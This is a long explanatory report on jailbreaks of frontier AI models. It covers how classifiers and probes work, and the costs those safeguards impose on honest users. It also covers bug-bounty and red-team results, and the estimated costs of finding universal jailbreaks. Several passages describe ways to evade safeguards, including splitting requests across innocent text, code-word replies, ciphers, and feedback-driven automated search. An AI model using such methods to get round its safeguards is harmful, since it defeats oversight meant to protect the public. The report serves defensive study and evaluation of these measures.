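The average for Opus 4.6 still includes many jailbreaks that wouldn't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. On 25 harmful biology requests, most of the 28 jailbreaks got through rarely or never. Some elaborate ciphers got through more than half the time, but they reduced the models' ability by roughly a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated method from UK AISI, evaded the classifiers on 92% to 100% of the requests and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by just 2%. Zhu and colleagues also found that the versions of this attack that best evaded the classifier didn't degrade the answers more than the other versions did. Developers therefore can't count on stronger classifiers to make attackers settle for worse answers.

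The performance lost to jailbreaks may still offer some protection in longer work. Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that require reasoning than on those that mainly test recall, and in a preliminary experiment with the model working as an agent, a selection of them reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Small losses can also add up. If a project depends on 20 answers and each is 95% likely to be right, all 20 will be right about 36% of the time. Reducing each answer's chance by 7.7% lowers that to about 7%. These figures are illustrative, and an attacker could catch some of the errors by asking again or testing the results, but this would be harder for a novice than for an expert.

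Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models and used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones, but they recommend that developers stop relying on jailbreaks to degrade a model's answers when they argue that the model is safe. Anthropic made this argument in its February risk report, citing limited testing in which most jailbreaks appeared to make the model less capable. Even a degraded model may be too capable for that argument to hold. On every benchmark, jailbroken Opus 4.6 reasoning at length scored higher on average than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak, and Anthropic considers Sonnet 4.5 capable enough to need ASL-3 protection.

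## How are universal jailbreaks blocked, and what does it cost users?

Some jailbreaks leave a model's abilities almost intact, so a developer can't count on the answer being poor and has to stop the harmful exchange itself. Anthropic does this mainly with classifiers. After a researcher appeared to have jailbroken Fable 5, the company told SecurityWeek that the classifiers run separately from the model, so a user who gets the model past its own refusals has not disabled them. Classifiers also burden honest users, because they make the model more expensive to run and block some harmless requests.

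### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic announced the first Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025. Sharma and colleagues built them from a "constitution", a list of written rules about what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the rules permitted explaining high-school chemistry or the properties of household chemicals, but forbade help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up production of restricted chemicals.

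A model with no refusal training then wrote requests covering every category in the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers expanded this set by translating and paraphrasing the examples, wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and having a model invent more attacks. They also added ordinary harmless requests, which help the classifiers learn what normal use looks like. Finally, they trained two classifiers on all of this data. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain.

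The input classifier checks the user's prompt before the model answers. It also looks for attempts to set up a code that would make the answer unreadable to anyone who hadn't seen the prompt. The output classifier processes only the answer. After each token, which is a word or part of a word, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The system stops the answer if the estimate passes a set threshold. Users can therefore read the answer as it is generated, without waiting for a final check.

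In an automated test with chemical-weapons questions, the classifiers cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and its refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The rules for this version covered only chemical weapons. A similar system trained on rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on real traffic.

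Anthropic's first bug bounty tested a different system from these two, a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. Its success showed that classifiers could resist skilled attackers when the refusal rate was very high, but not how much of that resistance would remain at a rate users would tolerate.

### Reading both sides of the conversation

Later testing showed that attackers could get past the two-classifier design by making the request and the reply each look innocent when read alone. They could scatter the request through harmless-looking text to get it past the input classifier, and have the model answer in code words to get the reply past the output classifier.

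*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes Anthropic's answer, a single "exchange classifier" that reads the model's reply together with the prompt that produced it. Testers found serious weaknesses in it less than half as often per attempt as in the older design, although the comparison rests on only two weaknesses in the new system and 13 in the old. The exchange classifier also cost 50% more to run, because a larger model now read every reply.

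To bring the cost down, the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front. It screened everything and passed on only what looked suspicious, about 10% of traffic. In the final version they replaced that first classifier with a probe, a very simple classifier that works on the model's own internal activity. A language model computes a long list of numbers for each token it processes and normally discards them after use. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

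*z* = **w** · **a** + *b*

Here **a** is the list of internal numbers, **w** the list of weights and *b* a constant. A high *z* means the exchange looks harmful. Because the model has already computed **a**, the probe adds almost no computation. For Gemma 3, an open model, the researchers estimated that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion.

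The probe has to judge an exchange while it is still going on, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. This is a problem because two conversations may open with identical, harmless sentences before one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for the shared opening. The researchers instead gave most of the weight in training to the places where the probe was most confident of harm, so it could rate a harmless opening as harmless without penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time so that a single odd word wouldn't trigger it.

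When the probe's score passes a threshold, a stronger classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

The combination works better than either part alone because the two parts make different mistakes. The probe by itself caught attacks about as well as a small separate classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

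### Why the first stage can afford to be suspicious

The stronger classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe flags, so the probe has to catch nearly every attack, and it can do that only by flagging many innocent exchanges too. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system refused 0.05%. Refusing every exchange the probe flagged would have produced about 110 times as many refusals.

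Anthropic puts the extra computing at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4, and describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, an 87% drop from the first generation. The 0.05% is a share of all queries, so it may include some real attempts at misuse. More importantly, the 87% figure makes the new system look better than it is, because a version of the older two-classifier design refused only 0.073% of queries when the researchers measured it on production traffic. Against that baseline, refusals fell by about a third, and two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one. The reduction in computing is much clearer, since the final system uses 3.5% as much as the older design.

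Misuse is rare, so most blocked users are innocent even when the refusal rate is very low. Suppose that ten requests in a million are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. It stops nine or ten harmful requests and about 500 honest ones. If the developer makes it strict enough to catch 99% of harmful requests, and it then blocks 1% of honest ones, it stops on average less than one more harmful request and about 9,500 more honest ones. A developer might still accept that to prevent the use of a weapon that could kill thousands, but would be unlikely to accept it to prevent petty fraud.

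### How one classifier serves two goals

The same classifier can keep a technique from being universal and make each harmful answer more expensive. A universal technique has to work on request after request, and the classifier examines every one. Suppose an attempt takes *t* minutes and gets through with probability *p*. If the attacker can keep trying variations, and each has the same chance, the average per-query effort is

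*m* = *t*/*p*

In the earlier example of a 200-answer project at two minutes per attempt, the project takes about 7 hours if 95% of attempts get through. If a better classifier lets only 10% through, it takes about 67 hours, and the attacker is blocked about 1,800 times, each of which may count as evidence against the account. The technique also no longer meets FAR.AI's 75% bar for a universal jailbreak. A developer could therefore truthfully report that it had eliminated this universal jailbreak, even though a patient attacker could still get every answer.

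Real attempts aren't independent, and some requests may never get through while others always do. Boundary Point Jailbreaking evaded Anthropic's classifiers on more than nine requests in ten, so *p* can be high again once somebody has done the search for a working attack. Still, the calculation explains why Anthropic doesn't have to choose between the goals when it designs a classifier.

### What Google and OpenAI deploy

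Google uses a similar design. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes Google DeepMind has put into the public versions of Gemini. The version studied in the paper reads only what the user sends. Anthropic's probe never blocks anything by itself, but in the paper's two-stage system, the probe allows low-scoring requests and flags high-scoring ones on its own. A full language model judges only the uncertain cases in between.

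Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model.

Very long prompts caused the most trouble. A simple probe that averages its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code, because the harmless text lowered the average. Google's researchers instead had the probe average over ten tokens at a time and keep the highest result, which cut the misses to 3%. The alternative of training probes directly on long prompts multiplied the training cost by 22.

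*Constitutional Classifiers++*, drawing on OpenAI's 2025 documents, describes OpenAI's two-stage system. A fast filter checks whether a conversation is about biology, and only conversations that are go to a classifier that uses more compute. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for signs of a jailbreak. Checking the topic is simpler, but it sends every honest biologist's conversation to the second stage and presumably fails if an attacker disguises the subject well enough. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.6 models have newer classifiers that monitor the models' internal activity, so all three companies now do this for at least some of their models. OpenAI may also cut off a single user of a developer's product for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, according to *Safety checks*, its page for software developers.

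### Why hacking is harder than weapons chemistry

A rule against helping to produce a nerve agent inconveniences few people, since hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask for that help. In hacking, however, attackers and defenders ask for much the same things. Kramár and colleagues note that harmful hacking requests also look somewhat like everyday programming, one of the most popular uses of AI models.

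Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the judge, wrongly flagged 14% of legitimate security questions chosen for their resemblance to attacks. It also missed about 9% of short attack requests and 21% of those that another model had rewritten as stories. The probe the researchers selected wrongly flagged fewer of the legitimate questions, about 7%, but missed 42% of the rewritten attacks. The researchers suspect that mislabelled examples account for some of the errors, and they say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

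A developer also has to decide how much weight to give wrongful blocks of different users. When Google's researchers set the threshold for flagging a request, they gave a weight of 50 to a false positive on unrelated traffic, 5 to a missed attack, and 2 to a false positive on a security question that resembles an attack. These weights make sense if the aim is to avoid blocking most users, but they also mean that security professionals, whose legitimate work looks most like an attack, will be blocked far more often than anyone else.

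Beneficial and harmful research can look alike in parts of biology, which are closer to hacking than to weapons chemistry in this respect. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

### Fable 5's safety margin

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it set a wider safety margin than for any earlier model, rather than trying to separate these ambiguous requests precisely. The safety margin is the range of probably innocent requests that the classifiers block anyway. After restoring access to the model in July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories of cyber use that its classifiers are supposed to distinguish.

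| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a client's systems with permission), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
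| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false positives |

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Professionals write exploits and run penetration tests every day, and Anthropic acknowledges that their work differs from a crime only in who does it and with whose authorization. A classifier can't verify either from the text of a request. Defenders also routinely use some prohibited techniques, such as avoiding detection by security software, but Anthropic bans these techniques because they help attackers much more.

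The line between the two middle categories also moves over time. Finding a particular flaw counts as high-risk only while other widely available models can't do it, so the same request may become acceptable as other models improve, even if Fable 5 hasn't changed.

At launch, requests blocked on Fable 5 went to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user was notified. The company or developer using Fable 5 can set it to refuse instead, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a report by DeepLearning.AI. Like escalation inside the classifier system, rerouting makes false positives less disruptive. The user gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none, so Anthropic can set a wider margin than users would otherwise tolerate. An attacker who doesn't try to evade the classifiers loses access to Fable 5's strongest abilities. In that case, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's cyber tests, according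 to the model's system card. However, the notice also shows attackers which prompts the classifier caught, which is the only feedback Boundary Point Jailbreaking needs.

Anthropic reported at launch that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the burden fell unevenly. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, complained that the model rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. The security specialist Matt Suiche found that a request to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards, although secure coding is clearly benign under Anthropic's own later categories.

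Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws it was supposed to leave alone, although weaker models could find the same ones. In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The fix therefore burdens honest programmers, even though the jailbreak, by Anthropic's account, had unlocked only routine defensive work.

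### Loosening the safeguards

Anthropic had blocked almost all biology requests at launch because building a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. In August 2026 it replaced the broad classifier. Its staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted outside experts, generated new training examples and retrained. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests that Fable 5 handed to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

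A developer can always reduce false positives by raising the threshold at which a classifier flags a request, but then more harmful requests get through. Better rules and examples can reduce false positives without that loss, because they help the classifier tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic says it took the second approach, and that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. Outsiders can see what users gained, but they can't check whether safety suffered, because the announcement gives no figures for harmful requests missed before and after the change.

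With Fable 5.1, released in September, users of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards, according to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Some of that improvement came from a policy decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities. Requests to write exploits, run penetration tests or scan compiled programs for flaws still go to weaker models. Anthropic had already set a similar rule for Claude Opus 5, which may scan source code but not write exploits. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 answers biology questions without rerouting because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that subject.

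Greater capability, however, can lead developers to block more requests. Anthropic kept a wider cyber margin on Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking, and its safeguards still trigger more often than those of Opus 5. The company's own benchmarks give a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. Anthropic says that rerouting some tasks to weaker models probably lowered Fable's results.

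Security and life-science organisations whose legitimate work falls inside the blocked categories can now apply to use the Mythos models through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company expanded these programmes shortly before it released Fable 5.2 in November. Everyone else gets Fable 5.2, which keeps strong safeguards in both fields.

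## What have bug bounties and expert red teams found?

Developers test their safeguards by letting people attack them. Some run bug bounties for outsiders, and some also work with red teams, which are people or programs that attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. In one bounty, 183 people searched for a universal jailbreak for two months without finding one, while a British government team got past the safeguards on a different company's model in six hours. The two groups attacked different systems and had different skills, rules and inside information, which may explain the different results.

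### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

Anthropic's first bounty, in 2024, tested a prototype of its classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic estimates that the 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to jailbreak the model, for a reward of up to $15,000. No participant got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions.

In the public challenge in February 2025, by contrast, four entrants passed all eight questions, one of them with a technique that Anthropic accepted as universal. All four did so on the last two days of the week-long challenge. Anthropic counted 339 participants, about 3,700 hours of work and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Exactly 339 people passed the first question, so the count probably leaves out anyone who never got that far. The challenge began without a prize. On the third day Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first entrant to pass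 every question and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. It eventually paid the four a total of $55,000.

Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged all week so that people could look for weaknesses in one fixed system. In normal use, it could have investigated users who kept triggering the classifiers and fixed the weaknesses they found. Faults in the automated grader don't explain why so few people finished. The grader refused to score about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that regrading would have changed 0.26% of the outcomes, and it regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed seven questions but not the eighth.

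For its next bounty, in May 2025, Anthropic raised the top prize to $25,000 and admitted only invited researchers, who tested updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 22 May, Anthropic (2025) announced that the programme had ended and that participants would move on to Claude Opus 4, but the announcement included no results.

Red-teamers then spent more than 1,700 hours on the next generation of classifiers, the system that combines a probe with a stronger classifier. In 198,000 attempts they found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, which Anthropic calls the lowest rate of any technique it has evaluated. At almost two attempts a minute, many must have been automated or slight variations on one another, so the number of attempts adds little to the number of hours. Anthropic's announcement also mentions a bounty in which someone found a universal jailbreak against the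 first generation. This is presumably the February challenge, since the 2024 bounty produced none.

Before Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, according to company figures reported by HEAL Security. UK AISI, Anthropic's own red team and other outside testers also attacked the model's cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that breaking them is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

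Within days of the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator announced that he had bypassed the safeguards with several AI agents working together. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic disputed that anyone had jailbroken the model. In July Pliny announced a universal technique but withheld it, so outsiders can't check the claim. 0DIN, which runs a separate bounty platform, wrote that it held 11 Fable 5 jailbreaks before one made headlines. 0DIN has a commercial interest in a high count, and its jailbreaks may not be universal. Even if all these claims are true, they don't contradict the bounty result, which covers only what its own participants found and reported.

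### What "none found" means

A search that finds nothing still limits how easy a universal jailbreak can be to find. Suppose that people like the bounty's participants find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of *r* per hour, and that every hour of work has the same chance of success. The probability that they find none in *T* hours is

P(none) = e^(−*rT*)

The probability of finding no universal jailbreaks falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3, so if a search of *T* hours finds none, the upper limit on the rate *r* is about 3/*T* at 95% confidence. For 3,000 hours, that limit is about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. If the true rate were higher, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours would be below 5%.

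One per 1,000 hours is still a high rate. People would find an average of nearly four universal jailbreaks in the next 3,700 hours. Even if the true rate were only one per 3,700 hours, the first bounty would have had a 44% chance of finding none, and the February challenge would have had a 63% chance of finding at least one. So the two results are compatible with equally strong defences. If the rate is constant and searchers find one universal jailbreak in 6,700 hours, there is a 55% chance that they find it in the last 3,700.

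The table applies the same calculation to each test for which Anthropic gave hours and a result. The last column shows how often a test would end without a find if the system's true rate were one find per 3,700 hours, the rate in the February challenge.

| Test | Hours, roughly | Universal jailbreaks found | Highest rate that fits the result (95% confidence) | Chance of no find at one per 3,700 hours |
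|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bounty, 2024 | 3,000 | 0 | 1.0 per 1,000 hours | 44% |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 3,700 | 1 | 1.3 per 1,000 hours | 37% |
| Next-generation classifiers | 1,700 | 0 | 1.8 per 1,000 hours | 63% |
| Fable 5 bounty, 2026 | 1,000 | 0 | 3.0 per 1,000 hours | 76% |

If Fable 5's safeguards were only as strong as those of the system people broke in February 2025, there would still have been about a three in four chance that nobody found a jailbreak during its bounty. Its safeguards are probably stronger than that, since Anthropic had improved its classifiers and widened the safety margin, but 1,000 hours of searching is weak evidence that they are. The February challenge sets a tighter upper limit on the rate at which people find jailbreaks, even though it produced one, because people searched for nearly four times as long. To show with the same confidence that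 the rate is below one per 10,000 hours, a developer would need 30,000 hours of searching without a jailbreak. At an illustrative $100 an hour, that would cost $3 million for one version of one model.

The tests aren't quite comparable, though all of this assumes they are. The questions differed, and Anthropic tuned the systems differently. The 2024 prototype's very high refusal rate must have made it harder to break. If the four entrants who got every answer in the challenge all count as successes, the probability that all four successes would occur in the second test by chance is only about 9%. That suggests the second test was easier, the second system was weaker, or both.

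The assumption that every hour has the same chance of success is also doubtful. Participants averaged about 16 hours each in the first bounty and about 11 in the challenge, but the four who finished the challenge averaged 50, so most people stopped long before those four succeeded. All four finished in the last two of seven days, which would be unlikely if early and late hours were equally likely to bring success. The results of 3,000 hours divided among 183 people may therefore be a poor guide to what one person could do in 300 hours.

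Skill matters at least as much as persistence. If only a tenth of the hours in the first bounty came from people capable of finding a universal jailbreak, the result rests on 300 useful hours. The highest rate consistent with that result is then one universal jailbreak per 100 hours of skilled work, ten times the original figure.

These results are encouraging for a developer trying to raise attacker cost, because they show that most people who try will fail, but they are much less useful to one trying to eliminate universal jailbreaks. If 2,000 people each spent ten hours attacking a popular model, they would find about five universal jailbreaks at a rate of one per 3,700 hours, and any of them could end up on a public forum.

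### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run similar contests with biological and, in the early rounds, chemical questions. The first covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on its own. OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get the model to answer all ten questions, starting from a chat with no earlier messages. For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the ten questions and the prize but added that the prompt must not trigger moderation. In both rounds, OpenAI also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts.

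OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the questions to five and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into a permanent private programme and doubled the top prize.

| Model | Round opened | Questions | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
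| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 5 | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July |
| GPT-5.6 and later models | July 2026 | A fixed set, number not announced | $50,000 |

Requiring a single prompt rules out techniques that build up over a long conversation or need adjusting for each question. Real attackers have no reason to accept such limits, so an unclaimed prize would be weak evidence that a model can withstand them. The rule does fit the main reason for prioritizing universal jailbreaks, though, because a single fixed prompt is the easiest kind of jailbreak to copy. The ban on triggering moderation also makes sense, because an attacker whose prompt works but is flagged every time may soon lose the account.

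When OpenAI doubled the prize, it didn't say whether anyone had won an earlier one. It may have wanted to attract more effort after a round without a winner, or to pay more for a jailbreak because the model was stronger. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, so they can't say either. Without knowing how many hours participants spent and how many jailbreaks they found, outsiders can't make even the rough calculation that Anthropic's figures allow.

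OpenAI invited four private organisations to attack the GPT-5.6 safeguards for more than a month from 3 June 2026, mainly to look for universal jailbreaks. The testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before launch, but it doesn't report how many universal jailbreaks the testers found or how long each took.

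OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 hours of processor time, and tried the best one on a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost as many as without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and after OpenAI made repairs, it succeeded on none. That last result applies only to this one attack, and UK AISI, which was testing the same model, kept finding others.

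### Ten minutes, then seven hours

UK AISI is the only outside body that has published comparable jailbreak times for several systems, and its results are the least favorable to developers. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, its experts found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards they tested. The answers they obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

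The report also contains the best-known evidence that safeguards are improving. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests for help with biological misuse. An expert took ten minutes to break the earlier system's safeguards and more than seven hours to break the later one's, about forty times as long.

The two times measure different kinds of work, however. In the first test, the expert took ten minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. In the second, the team took seven hours to develop a new universal jailbreak. In the cost formula, the seven hours are the search cost *S*, while the ten minutes are the time needed to copy a known attack. The comparison still shows progress, because the second system had no public weakness that an expert could copy. This matters a great deal against amateurs, who AISI would expect to need far longer than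 seven hours to develop such an attack. It matters less against a criminal group that employs a specialist, for whom seven hours is one day's work.

A single pair of systems also doesn't establish a trend across the industry. AISI found that some recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. The same model was often much easier to break outside biology, and some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. AISI has seen little progress in safeguarding models whose weights are public, because users can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any classifiers. Developers also can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

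Safeguards do not automatically improve as models become more capable. AISI used results from a public attack competition to compare models' resistance to attack with their scores on a difficult science test. These scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into its defences.

AISI's newer results, which concern hacking, are worse. The Decoder reported that AISI's red team developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including those an AI agent carries out over many turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

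With GPT-5.6, AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system, and AISI attacked it again. In every round up to the launch in July 2026, AISI's specialist team found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours. Some supported long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but AISI expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

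The team had help that a criminal wouldn't get. OpenAI let it read the monitoring model's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and showed it the classifiers' labels as it worked. In earlier biology tests, OpenAI had also supplied versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and had switched off certain safeguards and enforcement measures so that the team could attack one part of the system at a time. An outsider would have to work out much of this by trial and error, and might lose several accounts doing so. AISI's times are therefore closer to a minimum for a skilled attacker than to a typical time, and they don't measure how many hours an attacker without this information would add.

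This is also why the six hours for GPT-5.5 don't show that its safeguards were hundreds of times weaker than Anthropic's 2024 prototype. The prototype was built to block questions about weapons, where a classifier can be much stricter than in hacking. Most of the people attacking it were also less experienced and less well informed than AISI's team. A fair comparison would have the same team attack both systems with the same access.

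OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, describes the model as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer tasks. The company bases this on its own tests and on internal and external attacks, and checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer work. But the overview doesn't report the hours spent on attacks, their success rates or the number of jailbreaks found, so it doesn't show how long an expert would now need to jailbreak the model.

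### What bounties miss

A bounty attracts only people who think the prize is worth the work. The four successful entrants in Anthropic's February challenge averaged about $275 an hour, if each spent the average 50 hours. Across all entrants' 3,700 hours, the $55,000 comes to about $15 an hour, and testers can't know in advance whether they will succeed. OpenAI pays more for conventional security flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the maximum is for exceptional critical findings. This maximum is more than three times the top prize for a universal biology jailbreak.

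The size of the prize matters most in hacking, where a technique can earn money and a successful criminal group could outbid any of these prizes. A biology jailbreak has fewer buyers, and most researchers who find one presumably wouldn't sell it to a terrorist at any price. A low prize for a biology jailbreak is therefore more likely to discourage researchers from taking part than to lead them to sell what they find.

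Entrants also have to trust the developer to judge their work fairly. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object that Anthropic and OpenAI grade entries to their own weapons bounties, using rules that entrants can't see. A developer that advertises how well its model resisted outside testers has a reason to understate what they found. Anthropic's February challenge shows how much can depend on such judgements, although the company explained its decisions and paid all four finishers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals.

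Their other main complaint is about confidentiality. Anthropic's weapons bounty forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after they have been fixed, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Some secrecy is necessary while a technique still works. Anthropic's draft severity scale can give a technique a zero for how easily attackers could obtain it if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. But once the developer has fixed the vulnerability, permanent secrecy mostly protects the developer's reputation.

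Silence can also leave other companies' models exposed, because a universal jailbreak may work on several of them and the agreements don't clearly allow a researcher who has reported it to one developer to warn the rest. In conventional software security, researchers typically wait a few months for a fix before publishing, and can warn other affected companies in the meantime. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose the same for AI, and in the longer term an independent organisation that would receive reports, grade them and notify every affected developer.

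Some capable people may refuse to sign the agreement, though there is little evidence for this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite critical comments on the forum Hacker News, including one from a user who was interested in the GPT-5.5 bounty but thought the agreement was too demanding. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in how this system works.

Researchers who find a jailbreak in another company's model may have no one to report it to. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. Google relies on buttons in its products that let users mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the method that produced it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (then called xAI) about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received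 only an automated reply.

Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 avoids several of these problems. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

Better bounty terms would attract more honest researchers but not the people who want to use a jailbreak themselves. A bounty can stop them only indirectly, if somebody else reports the same weakness first. Suppose a model has 20 universal jailbreaks, all equally hard to find, and a bounty leads the developer to repair five. An attacker who had already found one of the 20 would have a 75% chance that it still works. The real figure may be lower, because one repair can block several jailbreaks, or higher,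 if attackers try techniques that the bounty's rules exclude, such as those that take more than one prompt.

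## How much money does it take to break a model?

Hours reported by different red teams are hard to compare because the teams have different skills and inside information. FAR.AI avoids this by running the same automated search against several companies' models and calculating what each universal jailbreak costs to find. In July 2026, it estimated the cost at about $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures include little beyond the fees for using the models.

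### FAR.AI's search

For the test, Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online communities. They adapted the techniques instead of copying them word for word, because developers usually block prompts that have circulated widely. Software then combined the techniques. More than 100 million combinations were possible, so the team tested 1,000 random ones and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together.

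The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of the five domains. Half were technical requests that outside specialists had reviewed, and the rest were more openly harmful in purpose. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least four, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, they tested it on all 72. The table counts combinations that passed the 75% threshold in at least one domain.

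| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Average cost of finding one at random | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200 | 0 |

Expertise helped a lot on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random combinations was universal, compared with more than three in four of the expert's. On Gemini, the share rose from one in 56 to almost half. FAR.AI doesn't give a price for the expert-guided search, but an attacker who had the expert's list would need only one or two tries on average, and would spend most of the money checking that the technique worked. The expert had to spread the 500 combinations evenly over 23 basic approaches and didn't tailor them to any model, so a specialist free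 to choose any combinations and tailor them to one model would probably do even better.

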